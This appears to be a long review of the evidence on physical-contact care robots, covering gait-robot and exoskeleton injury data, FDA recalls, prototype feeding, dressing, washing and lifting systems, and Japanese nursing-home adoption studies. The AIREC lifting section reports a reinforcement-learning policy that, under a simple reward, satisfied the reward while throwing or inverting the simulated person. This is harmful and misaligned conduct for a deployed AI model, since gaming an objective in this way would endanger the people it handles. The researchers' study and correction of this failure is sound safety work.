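Bessler and colleagues searched for every published study of stationary gait robots that reported whether adverse events occurred. They found 50 studies with 985 participants, and 18 reported at least one event. The events numbered at least 169 and affected between 8 and 13% of participants.

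More than half the events were skin and soft tissue problems, such as redness, bruises, open sores and discomfort from the harness. Another 40 involved muscles or joints, most often pain in a muscle or a knee. Patients with more severe disabilities had 21 physiological events, nearly all of them changes in blood pressure. The reviewers rated three events as severe: an open skin wound, a tendon injury and a broken shin bone.

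The patient whose bone broke had a partial spinal cord injury and had completed 18 half-hour sessions in a Lokomat, with the harness supporting half of the patient's weight. At the start of the next session, the patient complained of pain at the front of the knee. Nobody had noticed anything unusual during training. A later scan found low bone density, but not the severe osteoporosis that would have ruled out using the machine.

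The skin injuries came mainly from the cuffs and the harness. Only exoskeleton robots caused cuff injuries, presumably because they hold the leg in more places and can slip out of line with it. Every study in which the harness carried more than half of the patient's weight reported adverse events. In one study of children, two open sores formed beside the edge of a nappy. Many care home residents wear incontinence pads, so a robot that lifts them by the hips or thighs could cause the same problem. Another team protected a patient's thin, flaky skin by wrapping the legs in soft polymer sheets.

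These rates are difficult to compare because some researchers asked about every discomfort and others recorded only obvious injuries. Studies of one machine, the LokoHelp, reported 57 events among 22 people, while studies of the Gait Trainer reported nine among 301. Most of the LokoHelp events with a recorded severity were mild, and the LokoHelp researchers probably asked more questions. About half of the reports gave no cause for the injury. The review excluded studies that never mentioned adverse events, so nobody knows whether their patients were harmed.

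The record for wearable exoskeletons has similar gaps. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, a rare direct comparison, recorded 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with a powered exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with unpowered leg braces. The trial's numbers are small, but they show that equipment without a motor can also hurt people.

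### Exoskeletons at home

The best evidence from outside the clinic comes from a trial of American veterans with spinal cord injuries. Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 161 wheelchair users either to continue as usual or to also have a ReWalk exoskeleton at home for four months (*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*).

The researchers screened 424 people and excluded 210, most often because their bones were too thin. Everyone who entered the trial had passed a basic skills test in the exoskeleton. Those assigned to use it then had up to 30 more training sessions and had to pass an advanced test with the trained companion the FDA requires.

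The exoskeleton made no measurable difference to the main outcomes. Mental health improved by a meaningful amount in 15.4% of the exoskeleton group and 16.9% of the comparison group. A combined score for bladder, bowel and pain problems improved by a meaningful amount in 12.8% and 13.3%. The analysis counted everyone who left early as a failure, including people who had to stop because of the pandemic, but results were also similar among those who finished. Exoskeleton users rated their overall improvement more highly, though they knew which group they were in and may have been pleased to have the device.

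Low use is a likely reason for the result. Participants used the exoskeleton for an average of 86 minutes a week and walked about 1.5 miles (2.5 km) a month. The main obstacle was the safety rule requiring a companion. Participants gave a reason for not using the device 403 times, and in 44% of those cases no companion was available.

Eleven fractures occurred during the study, and the researchers linked two of them to the exoskeleton. Both were heel fractures that happened without a fall, as the person first stood and stepped in the device. The researchers suspected that the bones were already cracked, added foot X-rays to the screening, and saw no more fractures from the device. The other nine came from wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities, including a thigh bone broken while moving from wheelchair to toilet. People with fragile bones therefore already run serious risks in the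 transfers that a care robot might one day assist. These counts don't show that the exoskeleton is safer than a wheelchair, because participants spent far more time in their wheelchairs.

Screening has not always prevented heel fractures. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that a participant broke both heels after two introductory sessions and one training session, even though an experienced physiotherapist had done a full check.

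Falls have been less common in published studies, partly because users had a tether or a person to catch them. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* reviewed 15 articles, all of which described precautions such as an overhead tether or a person standing close by. In one of the studies, two participants fell a total of three times because of programming errors, and another fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. The tether caught them, but the same errors at home could have caused a broken hip.

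### What regulators have recorded

The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for powered exoskeletons lists 17 reports of injuries or malfunctions from 2021 to 2025, 12 of them from the last two years. Six mention a bone fracture, two a limb fracture and one a hip fracture, although a single report can fall under several headings. The list doesn't show how many hours people spent in the devices, so nobody can calculate a rate from it, and the rise in reports may only reflect more use. The number of devices in use is small. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) lists 350 units covered by the manufacturer's 2020 warning to customers about battery fires.

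Recall data published by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, include an earlier ReWalk recall, from August 2017, after complaints of lower-leg bone injuries. According to BriefGlance's *Lifeward's ReWalk Exoskeleton Shows Zero Fractures in German Users Since 2018*, Lifeward told a 2026 conference that fractures among users worldwide had fallen from 3% to 0.3% over six years. Better screening could explain such a fall, but these are the company's own figures.

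A recall in April 2025 is more relevant to humanoids. Atalante X, made by the French company Wandercraft, is an exoskeleton for rehabilitation clinics that balances by itself, so the patient needs no crutches. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) states that the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and let the patient fall. The agency attributed this to use error, and the recall covered only three machines. Until the company could provide new instructions, a certified operator had to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session. A two-legged humanoid supporting a resident could lose its balance in the same way, and a care home that bought it to save staff time might have nobody free to hold it.

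### What carries over to care robots

These trials are good evidence that a robot's touch is not too dangerous in itself. Machines held and moved hundreds of disabled people, mostly in repeated sessions of an hour or less, with few serious injuries. But therapists chose the patients, fitted the machine to each body and stayed in the room. A general-purpose robot in someone's home might have none of these protections.

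Selection would be the hardest to reproduce. Spungen and colleagues could turn away half their candidates, while a care home has to wash and move everyone who lives there, including the people with the weakest bones. The home could still use bone scans and skin checks to decide which residents a robot may hold. Fitting would also be hard because a Lokomat repeats one movement through cuffs a therapist has adjusted, whereas a humanoid would take a new grip each time, on a person who may be wet, half-dressed or slumped to one side.

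A robot that always needs a trained person beside it saves little labour, as in RATULS, or goes unused when nobody is free, as in many veterans' homes. But the safety record of these trials applies only when that person is present, so makers who want unsupervised contact would need new evidence that it is safe.

The modest benefits need to be interpreted with equal care. Therapy is meant to change what patients can do after the robot has gone, which is difficult. A robot that washes someone has succeeded if she is clean, comfortable and unhurt, even if she never gets stronger. The null result in RATULS therefore doesn't mean that help with washing would be worthless. But the veterans' exoskeletons were also meant to help with daily life, and they didn't measurably improve it. Allowing physical contact doesn't by itself bring a large benefit, so the case for each task depends on what the robot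 gets done and how much human help it still needs.

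## Prototype studies of feeding, dressing, washing and lifting

Most robots that feed, dress, wash or lift people are still prototypes, and researchers have tested them far less than rehabilitation robots. A typical study lasts an hour or so and involves about a dozen volunteers, many of them healthy and in their twenties. These studies can show what a robot can do and what tends to go wrong, but not how often it would hurt someone in a year of daily use.

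### Feeding

Feeding needs the least contact, because the robot can stop the fork just short of the lips and let the person lean forward for the food. Two feeding machines, Obi and the Neater Eater, are already on sale for about $8,600 and $6,500. Both repeat fixed motions because they cannot detect food or a face.

Newer research systems use cameras to find both. Until recently researchers tested them mostly in laboratories, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), because a laboratory lets them study one component while keeping the rest of the meal constant. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a robot arm in offices, conference rooms, a cafeteria and finally a home.

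The arm sits on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user selects a piece of food on a phone or tablet, and the robot spears it. A camera then finds the user's face, and the fork moves in a straight line towards the mouth and stops in front of it. The movement ends early if a sensor in the fork measures more than 1 newton (about the weight of 100 g) during the approach. This cut-off is very cautious, since ISO's limit for sustained force on the face is 65 N.

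The user can pause the arm at any time, send it back or steer it directly, and has an emergency stop button within reach. The arm also stops by itself if a monitoring program fails to send an "all clear" for half a second. Stopping is a good fallback for feeding, because a fork that halts in mid-air leaves the person sitting as she was.

Six people tried the arm on campus. All normally needed a carer's help to eat, five because of spinal cord injuries and one because of arthrogryposis, which stiffens the joints. The median time per bite ranged from 1 to nearly 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Researchers stepped in 24 times over the six meals, for example to move the plate or restart the software. Even so, most users felt safe, and they rated the robot above their carers for control and independence.

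One of the six, Jonathan Ko, then used the arm at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. An occupational therapist judged that he went from fully dependent at mealtimes to needing only supervision. But the robot had more trouble there than on campus. In some lighting the camera got the position of his face wrong, and Ko did not want the fork "nearing my eyes". A carer once put a cap on his head because reflections from his forehead were interfering with the software. When such fixes failed, Ko steered the arm himself. He found a starting position from which turning one joint would bring the fork to his mouth.

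No setting Ko tried made the arm approach from below his eye line. This is a serious problem because a force cut-off gives an eye little protection from the prongs of a fork, and Nanavati and colleagues list it among the things to fix.

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested a different arm with two people in their own homes. The arm can also bring a drink with a straw and hold a cloth at the mouth for wiping. One user has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to eat. The other has a spinal cord injury and can barely move their head, so the robot has to put the food inside the mouth. For that user the team fitted a soft silicone fork and made the arm yield when pushed. The fork's holder is also designed to snap at a weak point if the force gets too high, leaving only the tip of the fork in the person's mouth, detached from the robot.

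| | Campus (Nanavati and colleagues) | Home (Nanavati and colleagues) | Home (Jenamani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Meals | 6 | 10 | 6, one of them only a shake |
| Food picked up | 75% of attempts | At least 80% in 5 of the 10 meals | 87% of attempts |
| Food brought to the mouth | 94% for one user, 100% for the rest | At least 80% in 6 of the 10 meals | 92% of attempts |

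*The home figures for Nanavati and colleagues count only what the robot did without Ko steering it.*

FEAST's way of handling requests is relevant to general-purpose robots because their makers also want people to give orders in ordinary language. A user can say "Feed me as fast as you can", and a large language model turns the request into new settings. A separate check rejects any setting outside a range the team has chosen as safe. The model can add only three kinds of step to the robot's routine: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat, which the robot can begin only from positions the team has tested. These limits protected users when the model made mistakes. When one user asked to end each sip by pressing a button, the model also applied the change to the fork and the cloth, which was annoying, but it could not make the robot push harder.

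Researchers intervened 18 times in the six FEAST meals, mostly because of a damaged marker on the cup and a faulty network connection. Both users, like Ko, helped develop the robot they tested and co-authored the paper. They knew the robot better than a new customer would and may have judged it more favorably.

Bad timing is a separate hazard, since a bite that arrives while someone is still chewing could make her choke. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a robot that uses wearable sensors to detect chewing and waits until it subsides. When 15 volunteers ate alone, all found its timing appropriate, while only eight said the same of a robot that fed them at fixed intervals. When they ate with others, 13 approved of each method. Two people with motor impairments tried only the sensor-based method and also approved of its timing. These ratings measure comfort, and finding out whether the sensors prevent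 choking would take far more meals.

### Henry and Jane Evans

A stroke in 2002 left Henry Evans unable to speak or move his limbs. He and his wife Jane have since worked with several robotics groups, and he has probably used assistive robots on his own body more than anyone else. He steers a cursor with small head movements and has used a PR2, the two-armed robot that older people watched in the acceptance studies, to scratch his face and shave.

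The researchers tested the feeding robot with able-bodied people before Evans used it to feed himself. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which five able-bodied volunteers used to feed themselves yogurt. Evans also operated it remotely to feed an able-bodied person. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests of a later version with nine able-bodied people and then eight disabled people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Evans used this version to feed himself at home, in a demonstration without published success rates. The robot cost about $400,000.

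Grice and Kemp (2019) provide better measurements in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates by people with profound motor deficits*. Fifteen people across the United States, all new to the system, controlled a PR2 in Atlanta over the internet. Twelve of them completed a simulated self-care task, and as a group they made clinically meaningful gains on a standard test of handling objects. Evans had free use of a PR2 at home for seven days and did various self-care and household tasks with it. Grice and Kemp concluded that the robot was useful even with little autonomy, but that it was slow and people made too many errors.

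A blanket no-contact rule would have forbidden all of Evans's self-care with the robot. But he was steering it, so he chose each touch and knew when it was coming, which makes his case a poor guide to a robot that decides for itself when to touch someone.

### Dressing

When a robot pulls a sleeve up someone's arm, the cloth hides the arm from the camera. The robot also can't feel the skin directly. A sensor in the gripper measures the total pull on the garment, but that doesn't show whether the cloth is sliding smoothly or has caught on an elbow.

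In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), Wang, Sun and colleagues trained a control program to dress people. They trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many movements and learns from a numerical reward which ones worked. A robot running the program then pulled sleeves onto the arms of 17 people in 510 trials, with different garments and arm positions. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length.

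That is impressive for cloth, which is very hard to simulate, but an average of 86% is difficult to interpret. Many sleeves could have gone on fully while a few stuck at the elbow, and a person with a stuck sleeve still needs a carer. The trials also covered only one sleeve. To put on a cardigan, a person has to get the second arm in behind the back, which is usually the painful part for someone with a stiff shoulder.

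Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a second model in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* to limit the force. Simulated cloth does not produce realistic forces, so they trained this model on measurements from real dressing. Before each small movement, it predicts how hard the garment will pull on the arm. If the predicted force is too high, the robot looks for another movement that keeps the force acceptable and still makes progress. The system did much better than earlier methods in 240 trials with ten people.

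These two studies relied on people keeping their arms still. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), Hao, Wang and colleagues let 12 people move their arms during 264 trials, and the robot adapted to various movements as it put long-sleeved clothes on them. But these participants were able to cooperate. If a stroke has left someone's arm stiff or limp, a second robot arm or a carer may need to hold it up. *Manip4Care* (2025) describes a way for robots to grasp and reposition a limb for dressing and bathing.

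### Washing

*RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete test of bed bathing. The robot soaps, rinses and dries a person's forearm. It uses an ordinary photograph and a thermal image to work out which areas are dry, soapy or wet. The thermal image helps because water is cooler than skin. The robot then draws a sponge along the arm in long strokes and pats the arm dry, as nurses do with fragile skin, because rubbing can tear it.

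Sensors in the robot's fingertips estimate how hard the sponge is pressing, and the software adjusts the arm to match a target force. Because those sensors are cheap and sometimes inaccurate, the sponge also sits on four soft springs that give way if the arm comes down too far. Before the trials, each participant felt the pressure and could ask for a change.

Eleven of the 12 participants had no mobility limitations, and their average age was 24. The twelfth was a 45-year-old who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. Participants rated the whole wash 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for performance. The person with multiple sclerosis lay with the forearm turned over, a position the team hadn't prepared for, but the robot could still wash it. This participant's main complaint was the soap and water left on the underside of the arm, where the robot couldn't reach. Soap residue can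 irritate the skin, so a good comfort score for washing the top of a forearm doesn't mean the person is properly washed.

Madan and colleagues also point out that their robot plans its strokes from a picture and then follows the plan, so it would not handle a tremor well. Other recent studies have tested more kinds of contact, again with healthy people. *PrioriTouch* (2025) tested a robot that can touch people with any part of its arm and adapts to where they mind being touched. The robot wiped ground coffee from the arms and legs of eight volunteers, who had to keep still, and seven preferred it to the alternative. In *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care* (2025), a soft robotic hand patted and combed the hair of 12 people aged 20 to 27.

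Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, began by measuring how people wash each other. Three clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure pads each and washed six able-bodied adults aged 22 to 31 with a wet wipe. When the clinicians washed gently, the force on a pad was often below 0.04 N, too small for the gloves to register. When they used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the person. The people being washed also moved a lot.

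Robot makers need recordings like these to set limits for care, but the subjects were young and healthy. The gloves could not separate sideways drag from direct pressure, so the recordings don't show how much force might tear old skin. Ethics rules understandably kept the clinicians away from the chest and pelvis, so there are no recordings of the washing that people with incontinence need most.

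The team then had a robot hand copy a back wash on a mannequin at a twentieth of the original speed. When the robot only replayed the movements, it pressed much harder than the clinician had and made the mannequin shake. Pressure feedback brought its touch closer to the clinician's but created a new fault. Friction sometimes curled the fingers under, so they could not reach the target pressure, and the arm kept pushing harder to compensate. The team added a time limit to end these attempts. They describe the system as "not yet ready for deployment on human subjects".

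The best evidence from older people comes from I-SUPPORT, a European project that built a robotic shower. *A robotic shower system* describes the shower's motorised chair, which helps the person sit and stand, and its soft arm, which has sensors that detect contact with the body. Twenty-five older adults who needed help with bathing tested the system by having it rinse their upper backs. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the arm covered the whole target area when it worked automatically. When the users steered it, fully or partly, they covered only 50 to 60% and were less satisfied.

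So more control is not always better. Ko wanted to choose food he could see, but people can't see their own upper back to direct a robot washing it. Still, people can want a robot to do the job and want to be in charge of it. In *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities*, older people who shower sitting down wanted a robotic showerhead to stay under their control and fit their usual routine. They were commenting on design concepts and had not used one. The I-SUPPORT task was also gentle, since pouring water over someone's back requires much less contact than scrubbing it.

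### How people respond to being touched

A robot can upset someone even when it uses little force. In *Touched by a Robot*, Chen, King and colleagues (2011) studied this by having a robot wipe the forearms of 56 people with the same movement each time. The robot told some people that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. It also warned some people before touching them, but not others.

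Most people reacted fairly well to the robot's touch, but they were significantly more positive when they believed it was cleaning them than when they believed it was comforting them. The touch was identical, so the difference came from its stated purpose. This supports treating washing and comforting as separate permissions, even when the robot makes the same movement.

People also tended to react better without the warning, though this result was inconclusive. The wording and tone of the robot's warning may have been the problem. An unannounced touch could still startle someone into pulling away or falling, so the result doesn't justify removing warnings from care robots.

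*Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan on comforting touch. Thirty people talked about their worries for 20 minutes with RoBoHoN, a pocket-sized humanoid robot. The robot stroked 16 of them on the hand with velvet at about 6 cm per second, a speed that suits the nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking. The other 14 had no physical contact with it.

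The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Negative moods fell within the touched group, but talking about a worry for 20 minutes may be enough to lower them. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A study of a phone-sized robot stroking a hand also provides little evidence of how a resident would feel if a machine of her own size reached under her back.

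### Lifting

Japanese researchers built robots that could lift people long before the current humanoids. The research institute RIKEN built RIBA, which had padded arms and touch sensors and could pick up a person of about 60 kg. Its friendly bear face was meant to make patients less wary. RIBA-II followed in 2011 and ROBEAR, a lighter version, in 2015. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the Japanese robots of that period as semi-autonomous, because they followed a set path while a carer lifted the patient's legs or adjusted for height, although 凤凰网 reports that RIBA-II lifted patients independently.

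E-BAR, which Bolli and Asada presented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025, is a pair of handlebars on a heavy wheeled base that follows a person around. It can support the user's full weight as they sit down or stand up, and it inflates airbags to catch them if they fall. It doesn't carry the user, whose feet stay on or near the floor, so a failure is less dangerous than being dropped from a robot's arms. The prototype still needed someone to drive it by remote control.

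Miller and colleagues aimed for full autonomy. In a November 2026 paper, they reported the first transfer of a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair by a humanoid without human help during the lift. The robot, AIREC, has arms, a torso and a head on a wheeled base, so it doesn't have to balance on two legs.

AIREC's control program learned to lift by reinforcement learning in simulation. The team first tried a simple reward, which mainly encouraged the program to bring the robot's hands to the person and the person to the wheelchair. It hardly depended on how the robot moved the person. The team ran the training five times on the longer of two transfers, and only one run succeeded. In one of the failed runs, the robot carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles. In two it threw the person into the air, and in another it flipped them through a full circle.

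The team fixed this with three changes. The new reward encourages the robot to bring its arms and hands close to particular points on the person's shoulders and thighs. It suggests a rough path for the body to follow. And it gives credit for moving the person only while the robot keeps hold, by multiplying that credit by a "gate":

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

The variable d is the largest distance between the chosen points on the robot's arms and the matching points on the person, d₀ is 0.3 metres, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. When the arms are close to the body, the gate is near 1 and the robot gets almost full credit. It gets half credit at 0.3 metres and almost none once it has thrown the person. With all three changes, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

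However, the reward has no term for pressure on the person's body. When the team added random shoves of 300 to 500 N to the simulated person's chest, the robot learned to hold on more tightly. A tighter grip helps prevent a drop but could crack a frail person's ribs.

In the physical test, the team used a mannequin 155 cm tall that weighed only 15 kg, with its wrists and knees loosely tied together. AIREC replayed movements from the simulation at a third of the speed. It had no feedback about the mannequin during the lift, so the bed, chair and mannequin all had to be in the same positions as in the simulation. The robot completed transfers to two wheelchair positions, but the same movements sometimes failed, and the paper gives no success rate. The robot's joints were close to their limits as it lowered the mannequin into the chair, which often triggered safety stops that could leave a real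 patient suspended over the seat.

The demonstration proves that a robot can physically carry out a lift it learned in simulation. The simulated robot also adjusted to disturbances such as a patient slipping, stiffening or grabbing its arm, but the team has not shown this on the real machine.

AIREC also isn't strong enough. Its limit is about 35 kg, roughly the weight of an 11-year-old. Miller and colleagues estimate that each shoulder motor would need to supply 375 newton-metres of turning force to hold a 50 kg person half a metre away, compared with the 220 it is rated for. Their figure seems to put the whole load on each shoulder:

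(50 kg person + 25 kg arm) × 9.8 × 0.5 m ≈ 370 newton-metres

If the two arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need about 245 newton-metres for the same person and 295 for someone weighing 70 kg. Either way, AIREC would need stronger motors. Such motors exist, and RIBA lifted heavier people more than 15 years ago, so safety is a harder problem than strength. AIREC can't feel contact across its whole body, and the team can't guarantee that a small change in the situation won't make the learned program do something dangerous.

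A human operator would not necessarily solve this. The team asked an expert to lift the mannequin by moving a detailed puppet of the robot, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the expert could react. Companies that plan to have remote staff take over difficult tasks should probably exclude lifting people.

### Which tasks are nearest to use

| Task | Closest match to the intended users | What the robot did |
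|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 8 disabled adults, in the two studies from 2025 | Whole meals, with food cut up in advance |
| Dressing | Volunteers who could hold or move an arm as asked | One sleeve |
| Washing | 25 older adults and one person with multiple sclerosis | Rinsed an upper back; washed the top of a forearm |
| Lifting without a carer's help | Nobody; a 15 kg mannequin | Bed to wheelchair, with some failures |

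Feeding is the closest to everyday use, at least for people who can think clearly and control a phone or tablet. The forces are tiny, most users make the final contact themselves, and the arm can stop at any moment without leaving them in danger. Washing an arm or a back might come next, since it also needs little force and the robot can back away. Dressing is harder because a sleeve pulled partway on can trap an arm. Lifting is the furthest from everyday use and the only one of the four tasks in which the robot can drop someone.

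Even the feeding evidence is thin. The two 2025 papers describe no injuries, but they cover only 22 meals, and one person eats about a thousand meals a year. If a robot injured its user in one meal out of eight, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 22 meals. The true risk is surely much lower, given the force limits, but 22 meals are too few to show it.

Better general-purpose robots won't fill this gap by themselves. He and colleagues point out that high scores on general tests of handling objects don't show that a robot can safely keep touching a soft human body. Research also hasn't progressed in order of need. Help with using the toilet and getting out of bed is among the most urgent, but none of these studies tested a robot that cleans someone after they use the toilet. Researchers in the Japanese programme behind AIREC hope to have a robot changing incontinence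 pads by 2030, according to 凤凰网.

Researchers were present throughout the feeding tests at home, and carers also had to cut up the food, position the robot and refill the plate. When Ko was in a hurry, his carers expected to feed him themselves. Ko thought this would be reasonable whenever the robot took too long to set up.

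## Robots in everyday care, and reported accidents

In most of the prototype studies, the robot's builders were in the room. But many Japanese nursing homes have bought commercial care robots, often with a government subsidy, and used them in ordinary work.

### What the homes bought

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26% had at least one robot. The survey used the Japanese government's broad categories, so a bed sensor that alerts staff when someone gets up counts as a robot.

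| Type of robot | Contact with residents | Homes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid worn by the carer | The carer does the lifting | 4.7% |
| Transfer aid not worn by the carer | Usually holds the resident | 3.3% |
| Mobility, including help with bathing and toileting | Varies; often supports the resident | 5.3% |
| Communication | None needed | 2.8% |

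Few homes therefore had a robot that held residents, and only 0.5% had one to help residents use the toilet.

### The effect on staffing

Care homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff than those without. They were also larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, so good management might explain both the robots and the extra staff.

Eggleston and colleagues used subsidies to separate the effect of robots on staffing from the effect of how well a home was run. In 2015, some of Japan's prefectures (regional governments) began paying part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to about $1,000 in 2017. Some prefectures planned to subsidise none, while the most generous planned to subsidise more than one per nursing home. Homes in generous prefectures were more likely to buy a robot, regardless of how well they were run. If the subsidies affected staffing only by getting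 homes to buy robots, any extra staff associated with the subsidies must be due to the robots. Economists call a subsidy used in this way an instrumental variable.

By this method, having robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about 12 more people. The whole increase was in staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time. The survey counted workers, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have grown. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, though the fall in turnover was not statistically significant.

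Twelve extra carers is a lot to attribute to a few robots, most of them sensors. The subsidies came from a fund that prefectures could also spend on other improvements to care. The researchers controlled for whether a prefecture subsidised recruitment or better facilities, and they found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without robot subsidies. Prefectures that planned many robots may still have done more in other ways to help homes hire.

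A later study, *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care*, had a better source of random variation. It followed 200 residential facilities in one prefecture, where a 2021 lottery decided which could get a robot subsidy. Compared with the 128 losers, the 72 winners lost about one care worker each that year (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 2.20). The gap narrowed over the next two years. The share of part-time staff also fell slightly more among the winners, the opposite of the pattern in the national survey.

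Some lottery winners may not have bought a robot and some losers may have bought one anyway, so the effect of having a robot could be larger than one worker. But good management is much less likely to explain a result based on a lottery than one based on regional budgets. The lottery result therefore deserves more weight on staff numbers, and it gives reason to doubt the 28% figure.

### Restraints, pressure sores and falls

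The same group of economists has also studied the quality of care, using surveys from early 2020 and early 2022 (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*). The sample was 265 homes, which the researchers call small, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*.

Nursing homes that adopted robots restrained residents less and had fewer pressure sores. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports 26% fewer pressure sores and 7% fewer night-time falls. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, monitoring robots had the strongest link to both reduced restraint use and fewer sores. This is plausible for restraints, because staff who get an alert when a resident leaves her bed have less reason to keep her in it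 by force. The link with sores is harder to explain, but staff may have had more time to turn residents, or homes may have kept more of their experienced carers.

These results are correlations, because Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston had no lottery or subsidy here to help them separate the technology's effects from other differences between the homes that bought it and those that didn't. A home that was already improving could have bought sensors and reduced its use of restraints in the same year, and the pandemic disrupted every home between the two surveys.

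The results for robots that help with physical tasks are more mixed. Transfer robots were associated with more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists, which suggests that they let a home look after more people but doesn't show that care improved. Mobility robots, which help residents with everyday physical activities, were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that vulnerable residents can be at risk when they use new technology to move around more. Falls are a real harm, but counting them doesn't show whether the devices are dangerous or residents are spending more time on their feet and so have more chances to fall.

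The best-documented benefits in Japanese care homes come from robots that don't touch people, and supporters of a no-contact rule can fairly cite this. But a bed sensor only calls a carer, who still has to physically help the resident to the toilet.

### A lifting robot that staff rejected

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, watching how staff worked before, during and after a trial of three robots. The robots were Hug, which lifts people; Paro, which looks like a baby seal; and Pepper, a small humanoid that entertains residents.

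Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that care workers rejected the lifting robot Hug, perhaps more than either of the other robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and thought it disrespectful to move residents around "like a piece of luggage", as one of them put it. They rejected Hug even though the home seemed to need it. According to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, staff had to lift each resident who needed it eight times a day, and 86% of staff complained of back pain.

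The robots also made work, because somebody had to clean, store, update and move them. Wright found that this work took the place of the skilled part of care, which is talking to residents and getting to know them. The staff accepted other technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

These carers' objection deserves to be taken seriously, because they were turning down a robot that might have spared their own backs. But residents may not share it. In the Hong Kong survey, dependent older people leaned towards a robot for bathing, and some residents might also prefer a machine to being lifted by a tired stranger with a bad back. Others might find Hug as humiliating as the staff did.

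### How both findings can hold

Wright studied only one home, which isn't enough to show how often staff reject lifting robots, and the national survey lacks detail about the care of individual residents. The homes in the survey had mostly bought sensors, while the home Wright studied was trying out a lifting machine and two robots meant for company. The subsidy, limited to $1,000, would also have covered much more of the price of a sensor than of a lifting machine. Eggleston and colleagues' estimate therefore probably describes homes that the subsidy persuaded to buy something cheap, and provides very little evidence about lifting.

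The 2017 survey counted every home that had acquired a robot, even if staff did not use it. Marshall, citing Wright's book, reports that only about 10% of Japan's eldercare institutions had introduced care robots, and that fewer than half of the care staff in those institutions found them useful. The survey's figure of 26% is higher, probably because the survey covered only nursing homes, which tend to be large, and counted many kinds of device.

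Managers and carers may also see the robots differently. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 nursing home managers whether robots helped their staff. About 88% agreed that free-standing transfer robots reduce physical strain, and 86% agreed that wearable ones do. The managers could well be right, since the carers in Wright's account refused Hug for reasons other than a failure to lift.

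Reducing physical strain might not keep many more people in care work. In a government survey, 14.3% of those who had left gave lower back pain as a reason. Low pay is probably another reason, and even a well-liked lifting robot would not raise wages. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the minimum wage averaged 902 yen.

### More recent use in Japan, China and Europe

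Tosaka, Funada and Goto pooled three years of the Japanese survey and found that 1,250 of 4,688 residential providers (26.7%) had at least one care robot. Providers that already used other digital equipment had about three times the odds of having one. Fukuoka Prefecture surveyed its care providers in late 2025, and 382 of the 1,386 that replied (28%) had introduced robots at least in part. Only 17% of providers replied, and those with robots may have been more willing to do so.

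These shares are close to the 26% of 2017, which doesn't suggest rapid growth. But the Fukuoka survey went to all kinds of care providers, many of them not nursing homes, so growth in nursing homes could have been faster.

Powered suits and other wearable aids may avoid some of the objection to Hug, because the carer wears the machine and can still put her own arms around the resident. In 2017 more homes had a wearable transfer aid than a free-standing one. However, a suit still needs a carer, who can still drop someone.

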